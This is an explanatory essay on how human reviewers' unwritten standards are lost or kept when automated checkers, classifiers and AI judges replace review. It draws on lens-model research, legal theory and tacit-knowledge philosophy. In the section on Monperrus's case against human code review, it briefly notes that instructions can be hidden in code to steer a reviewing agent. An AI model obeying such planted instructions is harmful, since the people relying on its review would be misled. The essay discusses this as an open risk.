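# Which unwritten reviewer standards are lost when human review becomes automated checks

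## Reviewers, checkers and unwritten standards

In many kinds of work, a second person reviews the result before anyone relies on it. A programmer reads a colleague's change before it joins the shared code, a radiologist reads a mammogram that another radiologist has already read, a moderator decides whether a reported post stays up, and an annotator marks which of two chatbot answers is better. These reviewers inspect a piece of work and decide whether it is acceptable. Increasingly, an automated checker makes that decision instead. A checker may be a suite of tests, a list of rules, a trained classifier or a language model with grading instructions. Reviewers seldom have a complete written account of what they want, so whoever builds the checker works from a partial one. The reviewers' unwritten, or tacit, standards may or may not carry over to the checker. A standard counts as unwritten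 here if reviewers apply it without having stated it, even if they could state it when asked.

Software companies have described the reviewer's job in unusual detail. At Google, at least one other developer must review every change to the code. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes the routine. The reviewer attaches comments to particular lines, the author answers or fixes the code, and this continues until everyone is satisfied and no automated analysis blocks the change. Google has formal style guides for 15 programming languages, and for some of them hundreds of pages of further advice, but the standard for approval is still loose. Under the Google guidance that Willison (2019) quotes, reviewers should favour a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health" of the system, even if it is imperfect.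 Reviewers decide for themselves how much improvement is enough and what healthy code looks like in a given part of the system. Code review takes up thousands of developer-years at Google every year, which is reason enough to automate the parts that can be automated.

### Four kinds of checker

Checkers differ in what people must supply to build them. A test or a linter needs exact conditions. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A linter scans the source text for patterns such as an over-long line. Exact conditions are enough for checking formatting. Vijayvergiya and colleagues explain that these tools fall short on guidelines that have exceptions, such as naming conventions, and on guidelines that no precise rule captures, such as keeping code comments clear.

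A rule list needs a written policy broken into items that a program can apply one at a time, such as the spending caps in an expenses handbook, the banned phrases on a forum, or the points table of a clinical risk score.

The builder of a classifier trains it on examples, typically thousands, that people have already labelled acceptable or not, until its labels match theirs. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the model is not given the policy the labellers followed and has to infer it from what the rejected examples have in common. The choice of examples therefore matters. Google's AutoCommenter, which Vijayvergiya and colleagues built to post review comments automatically, learned from about 800,000 examples drawn from human reviewers' comments. Its builders kept only comments that linked to a best-practice document, so the model was not trained on remarks without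 one, however sound they were.

An AI judge, finally, is a language model that someone prompts to grade or compare outputs. It needs only a prompt, which often contains a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, and they sort rubrics by grain. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces everything to yes-or-no items. (They treat the holistic kind as a forerunner of rubrics proper.)

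OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an AI judge for content policies. A developer gives it the policy text together with the content, and can change the policy by editing the text, whereas a classifier would need retraining. It uses more computation per verdict than a classifier does. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. This could be because the labels carry some of the labellers' standard that the policy text lacks, but it could also be because the model misreads the policy. AI judges do make such errors. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) examines judges whose verdict on a rule changes when the same rule is part of a larger set.

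### An expense claim

An invented case shows how a review becomes a check. Ruth approves travel claims at a firm with a short policy: hotels up to $180 a night, meals up to $60, an itemised receipt for everything, and thirty days to file. She has two claims to review. The first is for a $240 hotel room, with only a card slip as proof. She approves it because she remembers that a storm closed the airport that night and knows the claimant is careful with money. The second is for three dinners at $57, $58 and $59, each with a proper receipt. All three were on a Friday at a restaurant near the claimant's house, so Ruth phones to ask about them.

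The firm then replaces Ruth with an online form that checks four conditions: the amount is under the cap, an itemised receipt is attached, the date is within thirty days, and the category matches the policy. The form rejects the storm claim and approves the dinners. It correctly applies the policy as written, but Ruth's standard included more than the policy.

### Six parts of a reviewer's judgment

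Ruth's two decisions drew on several things that the form lacks. The list below separates these things into six parts because they need different remedies. It is a working list, not an established taxonomy, and the parts overlap. For example, the storm is both a fact from outside the claim and the ground for an exception.

Some of the standards missing from the form are *unlisted criteria*, things reviewers care about that the check could have included. The firm could flag a run of claims just under the cap, for example, but nobody thought of it. These losses are the easiest to repair, because once somebody names the criterion, it becomes one more line in the check. Chen and colleagues use the label "implicit-expectation" for rubrics that try to capture what users expect but never say.

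*Outside context* is harder, because better wording does not help if the program never receives the relevant fact. It covers everything relevant beyond the item under review, including its history, its author's intent and the system it belongs to. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied five advisers at Georgia State University who worked alongside an algorithm that flagged students at academic risk. The advisers held 5,269 meetings with the students in their programme. Their notes show that they acted on money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances, none of which were in the administrative data. The study concerns advising rather than review, but in both cases a person hears things that the program does not receive.

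*Exceptions* are cases in which a reviewer sees that a rule should not apply, or that an unlisted reason overrides it. Ruth's storm is an example. In code review, old code may justify departing from a convention that a reviewer would enforce elsewhere. With an exception, unlike a missing criterion, the rule is fine and the reviewer wants to keep it.

*Weighing* means combining many considerations into one overall judgment. Ruth minded the missing receipt less because the claimant was reliable and the price was plausible for a night when every hotel was full. If a stranger had claimed an odd amount without a receipt, she might have rejected the claim. This kind of judgment is hard to fit into a rubric. Decomposability, one of the four properties by which Chen and colleagues characterise a rubric, means dividing the criteria into mutually independent units, but the weight Ruth gave to one consideration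 depended on the others. A builder can write some of these interactions into the scoring, but only the ones they already know about.

*Revision* means changing the standard itself because of what the cases show. *Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) gives an example from Facebook, which faced protests in 2008 for removing photographs of breastfeeding. The company changed its nudity policy to allow them, and its moderators then met cases the new policy had not foreseen, such as a baby who was not actually eating, or an older child or an adult at the breast. The moderators worked out what the policy should mean as they decided these cases. Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that an algorithm can at best adjust its boundary after the decision, once somebody has supplied feedback. This is true of trained classifiers but less true of present-day AI judges, which can reason about an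 odd case before returning a verdict. Even so, an AI judge's interpretation is normally lost by the next call unless somebody edits the prompt.

The last part, *answerability and teaching*, is separate from the verdict. A claimant can ask Ruth why she refused, and she has to have an answer. New employees also learn from her what the firm considers reasonable. At Google, experts in a programming language, called readability mentors, use review comments to guide less experienced developers, and Vijayvergiya and colleagues count this learning among the main benefits of the review process. A checker could match all of a mentor's verdicts without providing this teaching.

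### Rules and standards

Lawyers have argued for a long time about a choice close to the one between Ruth and the form. A rule has its content fixed in advance; a standard gets its content case by case. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, illustrates the pair with signs at a fairground ride. "Must be at least five feet tall" is a rule, and anyone with a tape measure can apply it. "Must be mature enough" is a standard, and would-be riders have to wait for somebody's judgment. (In this legal sense a standard is one particular kind of norm. Elsewhere the word covers anything reviewers hold work to.)

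In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule usually costs more to create because someone must decide its content in advance, while a standard costs more each time someone has to interpret or apply it. Rules are therefore more economical when there are many similar cases, which is also when firms use automated checkers. Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate question, a distinction that is useful for rubrics. A rubric with two hundred precise items is complex, but it is still a rule because its content is fixed before the first case arrives.

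Courts sometimes turn a standard into rules as they apply it, a process that legal scholars call rulification. Coenen's leading example is *Florida v. Harris*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2013. Police may search a car if there is a "fair probability" of finding contraband, and the question was whether a trained dog's alert was enough. Florida's highest court had required the state to produce a set list of evidence, including the dog's certification, its record in the field and the handler's experience. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It objected that the checklist kept courts from weighing the evidence as a whole, because strong evidence of one kind could not make up for a gap in another. Rulification can also reduce uncertainty and make courts more uniform, and a higher court can learn from the rules that lower courts try out, so Coenen does not conclude that it is generally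 a mistake.

Automating review need not turn standards into rules. Tests, linters and rule lists are rules, and a classifier's content is also fixed once training ends, though nobody can read it off. But a firm could prompt an AI judge to approve any claim that is "reasonable in the circumstances", which leaves the standard's content open until the model judges a particular case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that this openness is unavoidable when developers align AI by stated principles, because general principles do not determine how they apply to particular cases. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its models draws the same contrast between rules, which are predictable and easy to evaluate, and judgment, which can adapt to situations that nobody foresaw. Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and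 Standards*, expect the choice between the two to become unnecessary because machines will translate broad legislative goals into a vast catalogue of simple commands, one for every scenario. The machines would have to get those goals right, including the parts that legislators left unsaid.

### When reviewer and checker disagree

Ruth paid a claim that would have failed the form's checks. She may have known something relevant that the form didn't cover. Or she may like the claimant, have been in a good mood, or have been inconsistent enough to refuse the same claim a week earlier. We can't tell which by comparing her decision with the form's result. We would need evidence of how things turned out that doesn't depend on either one.

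Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, built a statistical test of whether experts add anything to the information available to a checker. If they don't, their decisions should be independent of the outcomes among cases where that information is the same. They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors had to either admit or discharge. The checker was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine characteristics such as pulse and haemoglobin. An adverse outcome meant that the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

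The doctors did poorly on accuracy. They admitted 86% of patients, and their decisions matched the outcome 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the adverse outcomes, against the doctors' 99%. Yet when the researchers paired patients with identical scores on all nine characteristics, the doctors could tell them apart. In 44 of 1,000 such pairs, the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. That was the admitted patient in 42 of the 44 pairs. So the doctors were using information that the score left out, possibly including whether a patient takes blood thinners, even though their overall accuracy was arguably worse than the score's. Anyone comparing only accuracy would have concluded that the doctors had nothing to add.

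People with extra information don't always use it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large US city who could overrule an algorithm's advice on whom to release before trial. The judges overruled it in 12% of the cases where it advised release and 54% of those where it advised detention, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. At the same release rate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with more defendants missing court or facing a new arrest. The other 10% did better. Both groups saw facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors, including race. The weaker judges also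 became harsher after hearing about an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence. The average across all judges hides the fact that outside context helped some of them and misled others.

Outcomes are hard to observe, even in these favourable settings. A detained defendant cannot miss court, so Angelova and colleagues had to use the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what would have happened. A decision can also change the outcome used to test it, a possibility that Alur and colleagues leave out of their framework. Schechtman and colleagues, who adapted the same test to the advisers in Georgia, estimate that two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly well targeted because of information the algorithm lacked. But they also prove that observational data alone cannot establish this kind of expertise.

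Much of what AI judges grade, such as the quality of an essay or the tact of a reply, may have no later outcome to check the grade against. Developers then usually validate the judge by its agreement with human scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects that the human scores may not be valid measurements themselves, because researchers agree so little on what human judgment is or how to collect it. A judge that closely matches those scores may reproduce the reviewers' knowledge, their habits, or some of each.

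### Four positions

Because the evidence is hard to interpret, people disagree about what is lost when a checker replaces a reviewer. Some think checkers judge better, because most of what reviewers add to the written criteria is inconsistency and bias. Others follow the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge and hold that some expert judgment cannot be written down, so any written check must lose it. A third group accepts that much of the standard is unwritten but expects checkers to learn it from examples, as reward models do when trained on people's choices between outputs. A fourth group thinks worse verdicts would matter less than losing the other benefits of review, which also makes somebody answerable for the decision and teaches the people who take part in it.

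## The case that checkers judge better than reviewers

People who think checkers judge better than reviewers can accept that reviewers apply unwritten standards. They can argue that much of what Ruth added to the expenses policy came from mood, fatigue, favouritism and misplaced confidence. A checker that leaves all of this out loses a little knowledge but avoids much more error, so its verdicts are better on balance. Psychologists have been testing versions of this claim since the 1950s.

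### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert forms a judgment from the person's test scores and history, while in the statistical method a formula combines them. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) recounts that Meehl summarised 20 studies and concluded that the formulas led to better decisions.

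Later reviews mostly reached the same conclusion. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) drew on 136 studies and found the formula almost always equal or superior to the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, but a formula that is just as accurate as the expert is still preferable if it costs less to run.

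In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) searched the literature and found no study in which experts beat a statistical prediction when both worked from the same codable information. Using the same information makes the comparison a fair test of how well each weighs it. But this also excludes anything an expert might have learned elsewhere, so these studies provide much less evidence about the value of outside context.

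### Models that beat the judges they copy

To fit a formula of Meehl's kind, someone needs to know how past cases turned out. Often nobody does. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula could improve on an expert even then. The method is to collect an expert's past judgments, fit a linear equation that predicts those judgments from the information the expert saw, and use the equation in the expert's place. Everything in the equation comes from the expert. (Psychologists call this bootstrapping, which has nothing to do with the statistical technique of that name.)

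Goldberg tested the idea on judgments that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on the whole pattern of scores, so adding up single scales should have been a poor substitute for their judgment. The task should therefore have given skilled clinicians their best chance of beating a formula.

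The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The typical model reached 0.31. By Dawes's count, 26 of the 29 models did better than the psychologist they copied. The models also did better on patients whom Goldberg had left out when fitting them. The best psychologist reached 0.39, and a formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others reached 0.44. But the models' lead over the psychologists was small, and in two of the seven patient samples the typical psychologist did better than the typical model.

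Goldberg argued that the equation can beat the clinician it copies because the clinician "has his days". Boredom, illness and distraction lead the same person to rate the same profile differently from one day to the next, and these random differences can only reduce accuracy. The equation applies the same weights every time. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "noise" for this unwanted variation in their 2021 book *Noise*. In the expenses office, noise would be Ruth refusing a claim on Monday that she would have paid on Friday.

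A linear copy of a reviewer removes noise, but it also drops any sound judgment that does not fit a weighted sum. Whether the copy judges better than the reviewer depends on which effect is larger, and there is an equation for comparing the two.

### The lens model equation

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, treats the judgment and the outcome as two separate functions of the same cues, such as test scores. Fit one linear regression that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the judgment. Each regression splits its target into a predicted part and a leftover part, the residual. Five correlations then describe the situation:

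- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is how well the cues predict the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and their predicted part. (The e stands for environment.)
- Rs is how well the cues predict the judge, the correlation between the judgments and their predicted part. (The s stands for subject.) Researchers usually call it consistency.
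- G is the correlation between the two predicted parts. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the best formula would.
- C is the correlation between the two residuals.

To derive the equation, scale the outcomes and the judgments so that each has a variance of 1. The predicted part of the outcome then has a standard deviation of Re and its residual one of √(1−Re²). For the judgment, the corresponding figures are Rs and √(1−Rs²). The correlation between judgment and outcome is now the covariance of two sums. Regression residuals are uncorrelated with the cues, so the cross terms are zero and two terms remain:

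r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Now replace the judge with the linear model of the judge. A linear formula predicts the model's verdicts perfectly, so Rs becomes 1 and the second term vanishes. The model's accuracy is therefore:

r(model) = G·Re

The model gains because Rs no longer lowers the first term, but it loses the whole second term. The seriousness of that loss depends on C, which measures whether the part of the judgment that the model misses predicts the part of the outcome that the model misses. C is positive if the judge is responding to a real pattern, or to a fact that is not among the cues. If the leftover judgment is pure noise, C is zero and dropping that part of the judgment doesn't reduce accuracy.

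Suppose G is 0.95 and Re and Rs are both 0.8. The model scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The judge's first term is 0.76 × 0.8 = 0.608, and the two square roots are 0.6 each, so the judge scores 0.608 + 0.36·C. If C is 0.1, the judge scores 0.644, well below the model. The judge scores higher than the model only if C exceeds 0.152/0.36, or about 0.42.

A judge with a C of 0.3 is therefore less accurate than the model but still has useful knowledge that the model lacks. Similarly, the emergency doctors did worse than the bleeding score overall but could tell apart patients with identical scores. The equation also implies that combining the model with the judge's leftover judgment, using the best possible weights, would raise the accuracy in this example from 0.76 to about 0.78 if C were 0.3, and by less than 0.003 if C were 0.1.

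### How much useful knowledge the models lose

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. Average Re and Rs were 0.79 and 0.80, close to the values in the example. Average C was only 0.05, and the median was 0.00. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, against 0.64 for the models. (*Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), the version published in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ a little.)

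The median of zero may not show that the model discards nothing of value in a typical task, because most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with students as judges. In many of them, the experimenters had generated the outcome from the cues, so there was nothing else for a judge to know. When a paper on such a task reported no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero.

The figures for experts are a better guide to professional review. In the 27 tasks with expert judges, C averaged 0.17, against 0.03 for novices, and the models outperformed experts by only 0.01, against 0.11 for novices. With the experts' average values, the equation gives a break-even C of about 0.23, so the typical expert came close to matching the model. C was also higher when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves than when they received them as numbers, at 0.13 against 0.03. Karelaia and Hogarth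 suggest that these judges were using information that the researchers had left out of their models. Reviewers usually have to find and assess the cues in a code change themselves, too.

Kaufmann and Wittmann excluded studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task, because professionals rarely get such feedback. The models beat the judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. The lead was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, and the range of uncertainty around the experts' figure includes zero. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems in a smaller set of studies gave a larger overall lead of 0.23. On these numbers, replacing an expert with a linear copy usually loses little accuracy and sometimes gains some, though experts may still have something to add.

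C can also understate what experts know, because the residual it is based on contains their noise as well as their knowledge. Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which cancels much of their individual noise. This average judge had a C of 0.13, up from 0.08 for the typical psychologist, and scored 0.35, slightly better than the 0.33 of its own linear model. So the psychologists did share some sound judgment that a weighted sum misses, but individually they were too inconsistent to benefit from it. Noise is therefore a reason to average several reviewers as well as a reason to replace them. Few organisations can afford 29 reviewers per case, and Goldberg suggests a model of the average judge as a cheaper substitute.

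*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, a 1981 paper by Colin Camerer, combined the same kind of equation with evidence from many studies. It concluded that modelling the judge improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can use the method blindly where outcomes are missing or vague. Outcomes are missing or vague for much of what AI judges grade, and the method requires only a record of past verdicts.

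### Choosing the cues and weighing them

Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, tested whether the models succeed by extracting the expert's policy and applying it reliably. They built formulas that contained no expert weights. They put the cues on a common scale, set each cue's direction so that a higher value should mean a better outcome, and drew the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task. They also tried weighting every cue equally. The table gives Dawes's reported correlations with the true outcome.

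| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from MMPI scores | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
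| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and equal weights beat both in every task. Dawes explains that weighted sums of the same cues tend to correlate as long as the weights have the right signs. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. The admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale changed from year to year.

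On this account, people contribute by knowing what to look for. Dawes cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. The features they had coded did predict survival when a regression combined them, so the doctors had seen relevant information but failed to use it well in their overall judgment.

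The builder of a checker can therefore ask experts which features matter and in which direction, have someone score each feature separately, and let a program add up the scores. Many rubrics work this way. The Denver police used a similar method in the 1970s to settle a dispute over which bullets to issue. Policymakers named the effects they cared about, ballistics experts rated each bullet on them, and the researchers weighted the effects equally because nobody could agree on weights. The top-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it.

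Adding up features works best when more of each feature is better, or at least no worse, regardless of the others. Dawes states this condition. Exam grades meet it fairly well, but code comments may not, since a long explanation helps in a complicated function and gets in the way in an obvious one. A reviewer judging comments could therefore take into account something that a sum misses. A sum also leaves out any feature that nobody thought to list.

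### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of the last problem. A formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who has just heard that the professor has broken a leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can see that this one will keep the professor at home. Ruth's storm is the same kind of rare but decisive fact.

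Defenders of formulas accept the broken-leg example but doubt that reviewers should therefore be free to override the checker whenever they see an exception. They argue that reviewers will see too many. When there are two possible verdicts and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases they override. Most of the bail judges who could overrule an algorithm did worse than it would have done alone, but a minority did better. A court or firm that wants to benefit from overrides has to find out which of its people belong to that minority, and it can't judge this by how confident they are.

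Dawes gives reasons why people misjudge their own record. They remember the striking case in which they were right and the formula was wrong. Some predictions also help bring about the predicted outcome. A waiter who expects a poor tip gives worse service and so gets one, and an admissions officer takes credit for a student whom the programme has taught well. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had outperformed it. People notice a formula's errors because some are absurd. A clinician may make more errors but can usually give a plausible reason for them. Dawes recommends that clinicians write down their predictions and later compare them with what happened. A firm could do the same with overrides, wherever the outcomes become known.

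### Monperrus on the end of code review

The studies so far compared experts with simple sums. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the case for a far more capable checker, the coding agent, which is a language model that can read and edit files, run tests and keep working until it reaches a goal. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that mandatory human review of code has become redundant for most changes. The paper draws on existing research and reports no new experiment.

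Monperrus first claims that agents can serve every stated goal of code review at lower cost. Those goals are usually finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Monperrus cites earlier work at Microsoft which found that reviewers rarely catch deep logical errors and mostly comment on style, small improvements and the author's intent. An agent can read the whole file, its history and the test suite, propose a fix and run the tests, at any hour. It can also enforce conventions such as consistent naming. To pass on knowledge, an agent can write explanations and update the documentation with every change, which Monperrus considers more reliable than a busy colleague's offhand remarks.

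At many firms, an agent now writes the code and a person must approve it. Monperrus calls this a dead end because the approval gives no real assurance. Agents produce long, plausible changes whose errors are hard to see by reading, so people approve them because they look right and pass the tests. Agents also write faster than people can read, so the review queue grows and people read less carefully. Monperrus would have a separate agent review the code instead.

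Finally, Monperrus believes that human review of routine changes already takes more time than it is worth. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for a human reviewer to find, but the review takes just as long. People would still review high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

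Monperrus addresses several objections to review by agents. Agents may miss defects without any sign of doubt, so he would require several independent agents to agree and would train them to abstain when unsure. A reviewing agent may also share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, and for this he proposes a specialised security model. Someone could hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside the code, and Monperrus says no complete defence against this exists. Another objection is that only people can judge whether a change fits the design of the whole system. He replies that reviewers of individual changes seldom do this anyway, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews are the better place for it.

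The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. The paper measures agents' ability mainly by SWE-bench, a set of real software problems of which the best agents solve more than 80%. A solution counts if it passes the project's tests, so the results show that agents can write working code, but not directly that they can judge whether someone else's code should be accepted. The paper also cites studies in which automated review comments were comparable to those of trained reviewers. But if human reviewers are as weak at finding defects as Monperrus argues, matching them is a modest achievement. The paper makes no separate argument about team awareness. There is also no head-to-head comparison like the Swedish mammography trial, which randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

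Monperrus also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, which would give them the advantage of Goldberg's equations, which return the same verdict every time. A language model's answer, however, can change between runs or with the wording of the prompt. Requiring several agents to agree could reduce this noise, much as averaging helped the psychologists, but only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

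Monperrus concedes a genuine risk that teams will have fewer of the informal conversations through which tacit knowledge spreads, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to make up for them. In the conclusion, Monperrus also leaves to people any change whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has access to, but does not estimate how many changes that covers. Under the proposed system, a person steps in only when an agent reports uncertainty or the change crosses a preset risk threshold, and an agent that has never seen a requirement may have no reason to be uncertain.

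## The case that some expert judgment cannot be written down

When an agent misses a requirement that nobody gave it, the obvious remedy is to write the requirement down. Ruth's firm, for example, could add a line about closed airports to its form. Followers of Michael Polanyi think this remedy is limited because nobody could write down everything a good reviewer knows, however long they spent. They draw on several arguments from twentieth-century philosophy, some of which prove less than they seem to.

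### Applying a rule

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the Oxford philosopher Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The poor player can recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't notice which one fits the position or can't see how to use it. The clever player could add instructions for applying them, but his pupil might apply those badly too and need further instructions, and so on without end. Anyone who plays well must therefore at some point apply a rule without consulting another. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing any set of truths about it.

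The same thing happens with guidelines for code comments. Reviewers want comments to be clear. Someone could add to the guidelines that a clear comment explains why the code does what it does, and then that it should leave out obvious reasons, but the reader still has to judge which reasons are obvious.

However, the regress does not show that only a person can apply a rule. The expense form enforces its $180 cap without needing a further rule, because its programmer built it to. Ryle also thought that expert standards could be put into words, since he held that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to state the reasons behind what a skilled person does. He denied only that a list of such statements could give the skill to someone who lacked it.

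Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil has learned to write a number series by adding 2 each time. He does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008. When his teacher objects, he says he is going on in the same way as before. The examples he has seen do not rule out his interpretation of the rule, and he could misread any further explanation too. Most pupils still continue with 1,002, which Wittgenstein attributes to shared training and customs, not to a fuller rule in their heads.

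Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, uses algebra as an example of knowledge that can't be fully written down. A teacher can show a class how to solve equations in a particular week, but no such lesson covers the fact that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, and the same on any day of the week. A full list of such facts would have to include every past use of x, and it still wouldn't show what x means the next time it is used.

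Wittgenstein's problem affects every rule, even the fairground's five-foot height minimum, which people follow without trouble. So a firm can't use the problem to work out which of its reviewers' standards an automated checker will miss. At most, it is a reason to expect trouble with cases unlike those on which the reviewers learned to agree.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." His earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), explains why. People attend to some things by relying on others. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small movements for balance. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on its features. Polanyi calls awareness of the road or the face focal, and awareness of the movements or the features subsidiary. People can describe what they attend to but often not what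 they rely on, and their performance suffers if they switch their attention to it, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

Polanyi thought expert recognition works the same way. British police kept a slide file of 550 eyes, lips, chins and other features. A witness could use it to assemble a suspect's likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but the lists are useless to them until they have practised at the bedside.

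An expert who cannot state a criterion may still be using one, and somebody else may be able to find it. Polanyi accepts that studies of people's movements can identify parts of a skill that the performer could not name. Goldberg's equations similarly estimated, from the psychologists' past ratings, how much weight each test score had carried. Polanyi argues that such analyses are always incomplete, because a human learner must still discover how to put the parts together. A program can apply the whole equation without this step, although it will lack whatever the equation missed.

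### Copying a laser

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied how well written sources convey expertise. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and other laboratories tried to build their own. Collins interviewed physicists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. They learned through visits, phone calls and exchanges of staff, and only from people who had built a working laser. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one failed.

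Some of what the papers left out was simple. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalls that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance, or opposition to changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Another group could not machine its electrodes to the exact curves its source had recommended, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. Rivalry also played a part, and one scientist told Collins that he always told the truth but not the whole truth.

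A sentence about the length of the lead would have helped, so this piece of knowledge was unsaid but not unsayable. Collins came to a similar view. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, defends the division of tacit knowledge into three kinds that he had proposed in a 2010 book:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is unsaid for social reasons. Someone is keeping a secret, or doesn't realise what another person needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind.
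- *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the abilities and limits of the human body, as balancing on a bicycle does. Collins thinks that people could in principle state all of it.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living there. Collins gives the example of riding the same bicycle through traffic. He thinks nobody can state this kind "as far as we can foresee", which leaves open that somebody eventually will.

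Relational knowledge includes unlisted criteria such as Ruth's suspicion of claims just under the cap, which the firm could have learned about by asking her. It also includes outside context that somebody has but has not passed on. Somatic knowledge includes much of the weighing a reviewer does. A radiologist may see that a shadow looks wrong but be unable to report how much its edge, density and position each contributed, because people have little access to how their own perception works.

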